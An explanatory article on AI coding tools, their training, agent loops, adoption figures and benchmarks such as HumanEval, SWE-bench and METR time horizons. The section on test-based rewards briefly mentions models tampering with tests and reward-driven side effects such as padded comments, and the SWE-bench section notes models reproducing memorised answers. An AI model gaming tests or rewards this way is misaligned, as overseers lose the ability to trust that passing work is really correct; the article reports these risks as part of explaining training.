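# How AI code generation tools change the coding phase of software development

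## What are AI code generation tools, and what is the coding phase?

AI code generation tools are programs that write code from a written request or from a developer's unfinished code. The first widely used one was GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021 and suggested the next few lines as the developer typed. The tools of 2026 also search a whole project, edit many files, run the tests, and try again when a test fails.

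All of these tools use language models. A language model is a program that predicts which piece of text is likely to come next, based on the text so far. These pieces, called tokens, are short words, parts of words or symbols. Developers train the model on very large amounts of text, including code. The prompt is the text the model receives as input, such as a question, an instruction or the top half of a file.

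Writing code is only one stage of making software, but claims about how AI affects "software development" are often only about that stage.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose a firm runs a website where customers can see their invoices, and a customer asks for overdue invoices to appear in red. Someone on the software team records the request as an issue, an entry in the team's shared list of tasks. The team then works out exactly what the customer wants, and decides that an invoice due today does not count as overdue. Before anyone writes code, the team also designs the change. Either the firm's server or the customer's browser could identify late invoices, and the team picks the server because the clock on a customer's computer may be wrong.

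The coding phase starts when a developer takes on the issue. The developer opens a branch, a separate line of work where unfinished changes don't affect anyone else, and writes, runs and corrects the new code there. The developer also writes unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected result. For example, one test might give the new code an invoice due yesterday and check that it returns "overdue", while another might give it an invoice due today and check that it returns "not overdue". Along the way, the developer saves the work in commits. A commit is a saved, reversible set of changes with a short description. Together, the commits form the project's history, which lets the team see who changed what and undo changes.

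When the change looks finished, the developer ends the coding phase by opening a pull request, which submits the change for others to review before it enters the main code. Many teams then run all the project's tests, and a colleague reads the code and may ask for modifications, in which case the developer goes back to coding for a while. Once the reviewer is satisfied, someone merges the change (adds it to the main code). The customer sees no red until the next release, a numbered version of the software that the team makes available to users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes much the same sequence for projects on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where a large part of the world's developers store code and work on it together.

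The coding phase is the part of the work in which a developer writes, runs and corrects a change that the team has already decided on. In practice, it can overlap with other phases. For example, a developer may discover halfway through coding that nobody has thought about invoices the customer has partly paid, and the team has to reopen the design. The distinction still matters when reading the evidence, because a tool may greatly shorten the coding phase without reducing the days a pull request waits for a reviewer.

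### What a developer does while coding

Writing new lines of code is one of several tasks in the coding phase. The developer first has to find the place to change, such as the one file among perhaps thousands that builds the list of invoices. A developer new to the project may take longer to find that file than to change it. The developer then has to recall how to call a library, which is a package of ready-made code. Using a library for handling dates, for example, requires knowing the name of the function that compares two dates and the order in which to give it the dates. Many developers look up such details every time.

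After writing the code, the developer runs the program and might find that invoices due today also turn red. Debugging is the search for the cause, here a comparison that reads "on or before today" instead of "before today". The developer writes unit tests last, or first if they prefer to write down the expected results before the code.

### Four kinds of tool

AI tools have taken over these acts a few at a time. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, distinguish the tools mainly by who operates the computer, rather than by the quality of the underlying model. Older tools only propose text, which the developer must read, put in the right place and run. Newer ones open and edit files, run commands and process error messages, while the developer specifies the task and checks the outcome.

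Code completion belongs to the older group. Deep TabNine offered it by 2019, but GitHub Copilot made it common, with a preview in June 2021 and general availability a year later. Copilot worked inside the code editor. If a developer typed the comment "true if the invoice is past its due date", Copilot would suggest the line that makes the comparison, and the developer could accept it with a keystroke or keep typing. This helped developers write lines and recall library calls. They still did everything else themselves, from finding the right file to working out why today's invoices appeared in red.

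OpenAI, whose model powered Copilot, released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Developers could now paste in an error message and ask what it meant, or ask for an explanation of code that someone else had written years ago. They had to copy text between the chat window and the editor until Copilot and its rival Cursor built chat into the editor in September 2023, according to Demirer and colleagues. Quispe and Xu report that in mid-2023 none of the widely available assistants could open a second file, run a test or read an error message unprompted.

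Coding agents removed that limit. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model "running in a loop with tool access" in pursuit of a given goal. The model's output can include a command, such as one to search the project or run the tests. A surrounding program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model's output marks the task as complete. Hobbyists and researchers built such loops around chat models within months of GPT-4's release, but the models of 2023 were not good enough to make them useful for work on whole projects.

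A developer supervises an interactive agent closely, describing the task, watching the agent edit files and run commands, and approving or rejecting what it does. Demirer and colleagues, who call these tools "sync agents", date them from early 2025. Quispe and Xu date the first agent modes in code editors to November 2024, with Cursor and its competitor Windsurf. The AI company Anthropic released the best-known example, Claude Code, as a preview on 24 February 2025 and for general use on 22 May. For the red invoices, a developer could type the request as the customer phrased it, review the three or four edits Claude Code proposes, and point out that invoices due today do not count.

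With an autonomous agent (an "async agent" in some papers), the developer hands over the task and comes back to a finished change. On 19 May 2025, GitHub introduced an agent that starts work when a developer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague. The agent runs on a rented machine in a data centre, where it finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and saves its commits to a draft pull request. The developer then receives a notification to review the changes. Devin, from the start-up Cognition, had offered this kind of delegation in March 2024, but mass-market products came only in the spring of 2025.

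An autonomous agent can thus cover the whole coding phase, from the decided change to the pull request. Whether a given tool does so depends on how the developer uses it. Demirer and colleagues point out that a developer can work through a problem with Claude Code or OpenAI's agent in small steps, or assign it a large task and leave it to work alone. Knowing the product is therefore not enough to tell which kind of agent a developer was using, and a study that groups its participants by product may mix two rather different ways of working.

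### The two products named Codex

OpenAI has used the name Codex twice. Codex (2021) was a language model trained on code. It produced the suggestions in the original Copilot, and its paper also introduced HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with unit tests that became the standard benchmark of the period. Codex (agent) is the coding agent that OpenAI launched in May 2025. It runs on much later models and shares little with the 2021 model except its maker and purpose.

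OpenAI withdrew Codex (2021) from its general API in March 2023 and directed developers to its chat models. In April 2025, it replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Much of the research on AI and coding dates from the years of these two models, so its results apply to the tools of that time. A paper's date also helps readers tell what it means by "Codex".

### How common the tools are now

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers around the world. Between May and July 2026, 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. Claude Code was the most common, used by 39% of developers, up from 18% in January. GitHub Copilot, long the market leader, had fallen to 21%, and Codex (agent) had risen from 3% to 16%. JetBrains sells its own code editors and agents, so it has a commercial interest in the results. However, it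 weighted the answers by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its products, and the most widely used tools in the survey belong to other companies.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, reported in *A look back before we look forward* (2026) that the share of developers using AI tools of any kind rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Use of agents rose later and faster. According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 14% of respondents used agents daily at work in 2025 and 37% did in April 2026, when the figure for developers was 40%.

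That 40% is far below the 68% that JetBrains measured a few months later. Some of the gap may be real growth, since the use of Claude Code about doubled over the first half of the year, but some is probably due to differences in who answered the surveys. Our World in Data, a publisher of research statistics, cautions in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) that Stack Overflow's annual survey relies on volunteers, most of whom hear of it through the company's own website, blog and mailing list. The published figures don't show how much each cause contributes. Weekly use now seems to be normal among professionals, but the share who use the tools daily is less certain.

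Developers use these tools mostly in the coding phase. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew and 61% used it to debug, while 20% used it to deploy, operate or repair systems that customers relied on.

Besides surveying people, researchers can count projects that use coding agents, because many agents leave marks, such as a file of instructions for the agent or a line in a commit that names it as co-author. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for such marks in February 2026 and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted a coding agent. The true share may well be higher, because developers can switch the marks off and some agents hardly leave any. Khosravani and Mockus (2026) show in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* that the count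 depends heavily on where one looks. In a collection of code that ran to October 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code by combining several methods. Searching only for the agent's own user account found 3.3% of them. Codex (agent) was common in pull requests but almost absent from commits.

A third thing to count is the code itself, and the most striking figure comes from Anthropic. In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, the company said its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026), a report in the Brazilian trade press, had put the share at over 80% in May, up from single digits when Claude Code first appeared. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic also put the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45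 times the 2024 average, a figure it repeated in an amended filing on 2 November. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

The journalist Rafael Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic's filing does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. He adds that the filing does not give the share of generated code that is used without human editing. The 90% could therefore describe somewhat different situations, though on any reading Claude produces most of the company's code.

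This 90% and the 90% from JetBrains measure different things, so together they don't show that the rest of the industry has caught up with Anthropic. A developer who asks an agent for one small fix a week counts in full towards the JetBrains figure and may still write nearly everything by hand. There is less evidence about code written outside the AI laboratories, and it is older; one estimate for the United States is that AI writes 29% of Python functions. Anthropic makes the tool, describes itself as one of its heaviest users and employs people who know unusually well how it behaves. Its figure is therefore better evidence of how much of its code a software company can generate with these tools in 2026 than of how much most companies do.

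## How does a written request become code?

Every tool described so far, from the first Copilot to Claude Code, gets its code from a language model that produces one token at a time. Since 2021, companies have changed how they train these models and what the surrounding program does with the output. This section starts with Codex (2021) because OpenAI published a detailed account of how it made the model.

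### How OpenAI trained Codex (2021)

Codex (2021) began as a GPT model, one of OpenAI's general-purpose language models. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained it further on code, as they describe in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. In May 2020 they collected 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub. They removed files that were probably auto-generated and files with unusually long lines or few letters and digits, which left 159 GB.

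The model was trained only to predict the next token in a file, over 100 billion tokens. Given the beginning of a file, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable next time. The largest version of Codex (2021) had 12 billion parameters.

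The model is trained to predict the next token in code that nobody has labelled as right or wrong. To do this well, it has to learn the grammar of Python, the names of common library functions and how a description relates to the code below it. Programmers often describe a function in a sentence just before its code. A model that has learned this pattern can respond to a new description with new code.

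OpenAI also had to adapt GPT-3's tokens, which were suited to ordinary prose. Python uses indentation to show which lines belong together, so its files contain many long runs of spaces. Chen and colleagues added tokens that each stand for a run of a certain length, which cut the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%. To their surprise, starting from a model already trained on English gave no better results than starting from scratch, although it made training faster. They suspected that the collection of code was so large that the earlier training made no difference to the results.

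### From a description to a function

One problem in the paper is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The prompt begins with the function's header, `def solution(lst):`, which gives its name and input. A one-sentence description and three examples follow. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12 because Python counts positions from 0, which puts 5 and 7 in positions 0 and 2.

The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the program around it picks a token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. One correct result is a single line that adds up the odd numbers at even indexes, using the condition `i % 2 == 0 and lst[i] % 2 == 1`, where `%` gives the remainder after a division. The model would then continue with another function, as in most files, so the program ends the output at a stop sequence, such as a new line that starts with `def` or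 `class`.

The program usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.8 raises the more likely one to about 85%, and 0.2 raises it to 99.9%. Chen and colleagues also left out the least likely tokens, drawing only from the smallest set whose probabilities added up to 95%.

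Each token becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a different token near the start can lead to a different program. If the function starts with `total = 0`, a loop will probably follow instead of the single line. For the problem above, about one sample in six passed the unit tests. A low temperature worked best when the model had a single attempt, but a higher temperature was better with a hundred attempts, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

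When unit tests exist, a program can run all the samples and keep one that passes. A code completion tool rarely has tests for a line the developer is still writing, yet it should show only one suggestion. Chen and colleagues therefore tried choosing the sample with the highest mean log-probability, the average of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities.

Taking the average matters because every extra token lowers the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each have a total log-probability of −1.05, while thirty tokens at 95% have −1.54, even though each of them is more probable. The averages are −0.11 and −0.05, so the longer sample ranks higher. In tests by Chen and colleagues, choosing by the average worked better than choosing at random, while choosing by the total could do slightly worse. Even the average only measures how closely a sample fits the patterns the model has learned,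 so a common mistake can score well.

### How an editor builds the prompt

With code completion, the developer often writes no request at all. The editor builds the prompt from the code around the cursor, but can include only a limited amount. GitHub (2023) reported that models fast enough for Copilot could process only about 6,000 characters at a time. The first version of Copilot used only the code before the cursor in the current file. GitHub later added matching pieces from the developer's other open files, after which developers accepted 5% more suggestions. Adding the code after the cursor raised acceptance by another 10%.

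A model that only continues text can't use what comes after the gap it has to fill. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, solved this by cutting training documents at random into a beginning, a middle and an end, and putting the middle last. Special tokens marked the three parts. The model still predicted the next token, but it received the text on both sides before it reached the middle. A code editor can now supply the code before and after the cursor and have the model generate the missing part. The model outputs an end marker once the new code connects with what follows. Rearranging half of the documents did not make the models worse at ordinary continuation.

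*Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes how JetBrains' editors choose material from the rest of the project to include in the prompt. The editor collects files from nearby folders and files the developer has recently used, then cuts them into overlapping chunks. It scores each chunk's similarity to the code around the cursor by dividing the number of distinct tokens they share by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. The highest-scoring chunks go into the prompt, which has room for about 8,000 tokens.

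This measure is crude but quick, and JetBrains wanted to answer 90% of requests within half a second. It also works for the red invoices, because a chunk that defines `is_overdue` probably shares words such as `invoice` and `due_date` with the code at the cursor. With that chunk in the prompt, the model can use the function's real name instead of making up a plausible one. Good context can even make up for a weaker model, according to *Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion* (2025).

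A stronger chat model isn't necessarily better at completion. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that chat models repeated code from before the cursor or overwrote code after it. Pavlichenko and colleagues found that some larger models did worse than smaller ones in their tests, and suspected that the larger ones kept writing past the end of the block. Both teams trained specialised models instead.

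In February 2025, GitHub also launched a model that uses the code written so far to predict the developer's next edit, which may be on a different line. GitHub first trained the model on pull requests, but it tended not to edit unfinished code. Pull requests contain only the finished change, not the steps that led to it, so GitHub recorded volunteers' editing sessions and trained the model on those.

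### Training models to follow instructions

Continuing a text is different from doing what someone asks. Chen and colleagues found that Codex (2021) produced worse code than it was capable of when the existing code contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt included an instruction to write correct code. It had learned to continue files as they usually continue, and buggy code is often followed by more buggy code.

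For GPT-4, OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the version with human feedback. People first indicate which answers they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these judgements to predict people's preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

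This training seems to have changed how GPT-4 responded more than what it knew. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exam questions as 73.7% before the training and 74.0% after. Most of the exams were not about programming, so the scores are only indirect evidence for code. The training let developers ask for a change in plain words instead of writing the start of a file that the model would continue with the code they wanted.

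### Rewarding code that passes tests

Human judgements are slow to collect, and people can easily prefer code that looks good but doesn't work. Unit tests are faster and give the same result every time. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) points out that this is why programming suits reinforcement learning so well.

A typical training task contains a copy of a project, a bug report, some tests that fail because of the bug, and other tests that already pass. The model makes several attempts at the repair, which differ because of random sampling. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the program makes the tokens of the two successful attempts more probable and those of the other six less probable. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the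 average and the model learns nothing from the task.

Researchers calculate the reward in different ways. In *Li²SAO* (2026), an attempt earns 1 only if all the failing tests now pass and all the others still do. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) gives partial credit:

reward = share of failing tests repaired − share of passing tests broken + a bonus for a complete repair

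An attempt that repairs three of four failing tests and breaks two of a hundred others scores 0 under the strict rule, but 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.73 under the partial one. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) also gives partial credit. Partial credit lets a model learn from a hard task on which no attempt fully succeeds, but it also rewards repairs that no reviewer would accept. To keep the model from tampering with the tests, both *Li²SAO* and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* apply its changes to a fresh copy of the project before scoring them.

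Companies train their products in a similar way. According to *Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train codex-1, the first model behind Codex (agent), so that it could run tests repeatedly until they passed. Cursor added rewards for coding style and clear communication, and a penalty for long runs that is heaviest on easy tasks, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Its engineers also had to watch for side effects, such as when the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments. GitHub's completion model also added too many comments, because an early version of the reward favoured long suggestions.

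Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at solving problems it could already solve. If it only improved reliability, the average attempt would improve, but the best of many attempts would not. Cursor measured both during training, and both improved. This is one company's result for one model, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve.

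### One bug report in an agent's loop

Suppose the team with the red invoices never wrote the test for invoices due today, and the faulty comparison reached customers. One customer writes, "My invoice is due today but it's already red." A developer pastes only this sentence into an agent.

The model receives much more than the written request. When the Codex agent runs on a developer's own computer, the prompt also includes general instructions, a list of available tools, rules about which files the agent may change, the project's own instructions and the name of the current folder (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The agent starts with this prompt, then repeatedly runs commands and receives their results.

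For the invoice bug, the run might go like this:

1. **Search.** The model outputs a command that searches the project for the word "overdue", and the result lists four files. With the first Copilot, the developer had to find and open the right file.
2. **Read.** The agent opens two of the files and finds that the invoice page uses the function `is_overdue`, which checks whether the due date is "on or before today". A model that has to answer in one pass, without this file, can only guess how the project does it. Codex (2021) sometimes called functions that didn't exist.
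3. **Edit.** The agent changes the comparison to "before today". An older model could have written this too, if someone had given it the right lines.
4. **Run the tests.** One test fails. It concerns the reminder emails, which should go out on the due date and rely on the same function.
5. **Read the failure.** The error message names the test and shows that it expected a reminder but got none. In single-pass generation, the model has finished before this information exists.
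6. **Edit again.** The agent gives the reminders their own comparison, adds a test for an invoice due today and reruns all the tests. This time they pass.
7. **Write a summary.** The model generates a message that lists the changes and the test results. Because it contains no further command, the loop ends.

Real runs follow much the same pattern. In a January 2025 example from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed a bug in 12 steps. It looked through the project, wrote a small script that reproduced the bug, changed the code and ran the script again. Other tasks took more than 100 steps. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites an analysis in which three agents spent more of their activity navigating projects than writing changes. Their failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than their successful ones, so a long run is not a sign of a thorough repair.

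The loop also depends on longer context. Each file and error message stays in the prompt, which has to fit into the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. OpenAI tested codex-1 with up to 192,000 tokens, and Cursor trained Composer 2 with up to 256,000, far more than Copilot's 6,000 characters in 2023. A run with hundreds of commands can fill even these windows. The Codex agent then replaces the conversation with a shorter version, which may leave out a detail that matters later. Cursor trains its model to write such summaries by applying the reward for the finished task to them too, which makes summaries that lose important information less likely.

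### What still depends on the wording

Codex (2021) had trouble with long requests. Chen and colleagues built requests out of simple steps, such as converting a text to lowercase, and found that each added step cut the share of correct programs by a factor of two to three. The model also mixed up details. In one example, when asked to add 3 to `y`, subtract 4 from both `x` and `w`, and return the product of all four numbers, it left `w` unchanged and multiplied only two of the numbers.

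Developers now often write very short requests. Cursor tests its models on tasks from its own engineers' work, where the typical description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. Yet the typical solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in those benchmarks. In one task, an engineer complains that a program reports failure even though a later attempt succeeded, and asks the agent to check the code and the logs. The cause is a bug in another tool that converts the code before it runs. The request doesn't mention this cause, but an agent can work it out from the material it has.

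Agents have a harder time recovering a decision that nobody wrote down. OpenAI gives the example of a bug report for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, about an option called `copy` that has no effect. A developer could resolve the complaint by making the option work or by removing it, and reading more code may not show which one the maintainers want. The invoice agent had the same problem with the reminders, and only got them right because someone had written a test. Without that test, the agent's first edit would have delayed every reminder by a day and still passed all the other tests.

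Developers can put some of this information in a file called AGENTS.md, which the Codex agent reads along with each request. The file typically explains how the project is organised, which tests to run and which conventions to follow. The invoice team could record there that reminders go out on the due date.

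## What can the tools build, and how often does it pass the tests?

Researchers usually measure a coding model by giving it tasks, running its code against unit tests and counting how often all the tests pass. The result depends heavily on task size. Codex (2021) wrote a correct short function on about 29% of first attempts. The best models of late 2026 succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a person a week.

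### HumanEval and pass@k

HumanEval, the benchmark that OpenAI published with Codex (2021), contains 164 Python problems, such as summing the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Each has a function header, a description and unit tests, 7.7 on average. Chen and colleagues wrote all the problems by hand because the model had trained on a large part of GitHub, where people post solutions to well-known exercises. For example, more than ten public projects there contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website.

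Earlier researchers often scored generated code by its similarity to a reference solution. That works poorly because there are many ways to write the same function, and one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches the reference. Chen and colleagues found that programs that gave wrong results often scored higher on similarity than correct ones.

Because the model picks tokens at random, one attempt per problem gives a noisy score. The team therefore generated n = 200 programs for each problem and counted the number c that passed every test. From these they calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes:

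pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all problems

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that all k programs fail.

For the problem about odd numbers, the success rate was 0.17, which corresponds to 34 correct programs out of 200. This is also pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that ten different programs drawn from the 200 all fail is 166/200 × 165/199 × … × 157/191, or about 0.15, so pass@10 is about 0.85. The simpler formula 1 − 0.83¹⁰ gives 0.84 here, but it underestimates pass@10 on average.

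Success rates vary widely between problems. The paper prints two other problems beside this one, with success rates of 90% and 0.5%. Ten attempts at the harder one would include a correct program about 5% of the time, and a hundred attempts about 39%. If every problem had had the average success rate of 28.8%, ten attempts at each would have solved 97% of them, but the actual figure was 46.8%. Extra attempts help a lot with problems that a model sometimes solves, but very little with those it almost never solves.

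### What Codex (2021) and GPT-4 scored

With one attempt per problem, the largest version of Codex (2021) solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems. GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none. Another version of Codex, trained on standalone functions known to work, solved 37.7%. That version solved 77.5% when it had 100 attempts per problem and only one had to pass.

The 77.5% score depends on having unit tests to pick out the correct program. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the attempt with the highest mean log-probability, the score was 44.5%. So the model could often produce a correct function, but without unit tests there was no good way to tell which one it was.

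Codex (2021) did worse on the harder problems in APPS, a collection of contest and interview problems that require whole programs. On the first attempt, it solved 4.1% of the introductory problems, 0.14% of the interview problems and 0.02% of the competition problems. Each problem comes with three worked examples. When researchers generated 1,000 programs per problem and picked one from those that handled the examples correctly, the success rate rose to 22.8% on the introductory problems but only 3.0% on the competition problems.

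The pass rate also fell as descriptions got longer. Each added step in a request cut it by a factor of two to three, so four extra steps would cut it by a factor of between 16 and 81. Chen and colleagues point out that a person who can write a program with two such steps can normally write one with six.

GPT-4 solved 67.0% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, according to OpenAI's technical report of March 2023, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. In the same report, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. It had become fairly reliable at short, familiar functions but was still poor at problems that needed a clever method.

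### Why short functions stopped being informative

By the middle of 2024, the leading models solved about 90% of HumanEval. Each problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, so a two-point lead is a difference of about three problems, which can be due to chance. OpenAI found that a quarter of the problems appeared in GPT-4's training data, although the model did only slightly worse on the rest.

Even a perfect HumanEval score would be little evidence of how well a model handles most of the coding phase. The HumanEval version of the invoice example would give the model a function name, `is_overdue`, along with named inputs, a description of the function's behaviour and an example or two. A model could solve it without searching the project, reading anyone else's code or learning that the reminder emails use the same function, which were the hard parts of the job for a developer.

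### SWE-bench: real issues in real projects

Researchers from Princeton University and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in October 2023 to test this kind of work. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests, which left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, the model receives the issue as its author wrote it and the whole project as it stood before the repair, and must produce a change to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the model has not seen, taken from the developers' pull request. As with some of the training rewards, a partial repair gets no credit. The puzzling report about scikit-learn's `copy` option is one of these tasks.

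The projects average 438,000 lines of code. The developers' own repairs changed an average of 33 lines, though a few very large repairs raise that average, and most changed only one or two files. The model therefore has to find the small part of a large project that needs changing and fix it without breaking anything else.

The best model in the first tests, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 2.0% of the tasks, working in a single pass with files chosen by a keyword search. Given exactly the files that the developers had edited, it still solved only 4.8%, so missing the right files explained only some of its failures.

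Scores rose quickly once agents could search the project and run code. These are some of the results that developers reported for their own products:

| Date | Model or agent | Set of tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 (tested by the benchmark's makers) | Full SWE-bench | 2.0% |
| March 2024 | Devin | A random quarter of it | 13.9% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% |
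| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Verified | 49.0% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 62.3% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 80.9% |

Part of the rise came from a change in the tasks. In August 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers check 1,699 of the tasks and rejected 68% because the issue was too vague, the tests could fail a correct repair, or there was another serious fault. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed this check. GPT-4o solved 16% of the full benchmark and 33% of Verified, so about half of its score on Verified came from removing bad tasks. The increase from 33% to 81% happened on the same 500 tasks and largely reflects better models and agents.

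OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. It had examined 138 tasks that its models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them, despite the earlier check. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. It also found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce details of the original repairs from memory. The projects are public and popular, so their history almost inevitably ends up in training data. A correct repair written without having seen the original would fail some of the faulty tests, so a model that scores well above 84% might owe some of its success to having seen the answers.

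OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages, and the repairs are longer. Some of the projects are private, so models are less likely to have trained on them. At release, the best model solved about 23% of the public tasks, while top scores on Verified were above 70%.

Model developers now also report results on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks such as building a program or repairing a server's settings. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its 2026 model, features Terminal-Bench 4.0 among the main results. The announcement also reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so ExploitBench can't measure further progress.

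OpenAI also reports results on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This ability matters for coding because some faults are visible only on the screen. An agent that can use a browser can open the invoice page and check which invoices are red.

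### How long a task can a model complete?

Percentage scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and they become less useful as they near 100%. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length, in hours of human work, of tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

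METR first needs a time for each task. It usually pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. Each model attempts each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. One way to write it is:

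chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. Its horizon is two hours at 50% reliability but only half an hour at 80%, so readers need to know which reliability level a headline figure uses.

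The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Starting the agent again would help only with that last third, much as extra attempts did on HumanEval.

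Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

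The latest results are in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week would be at the top of Cotra's range. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, or about 11 months at that pace.

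### How exact the horizons are

The growth in time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one model. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the rest were estimates. With so few long tasks, a few results can greatly change a strong model's horizon, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human times for the new collection are also estimates.

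In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed more. METR's averages leave out people who failed a task, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler did not check whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

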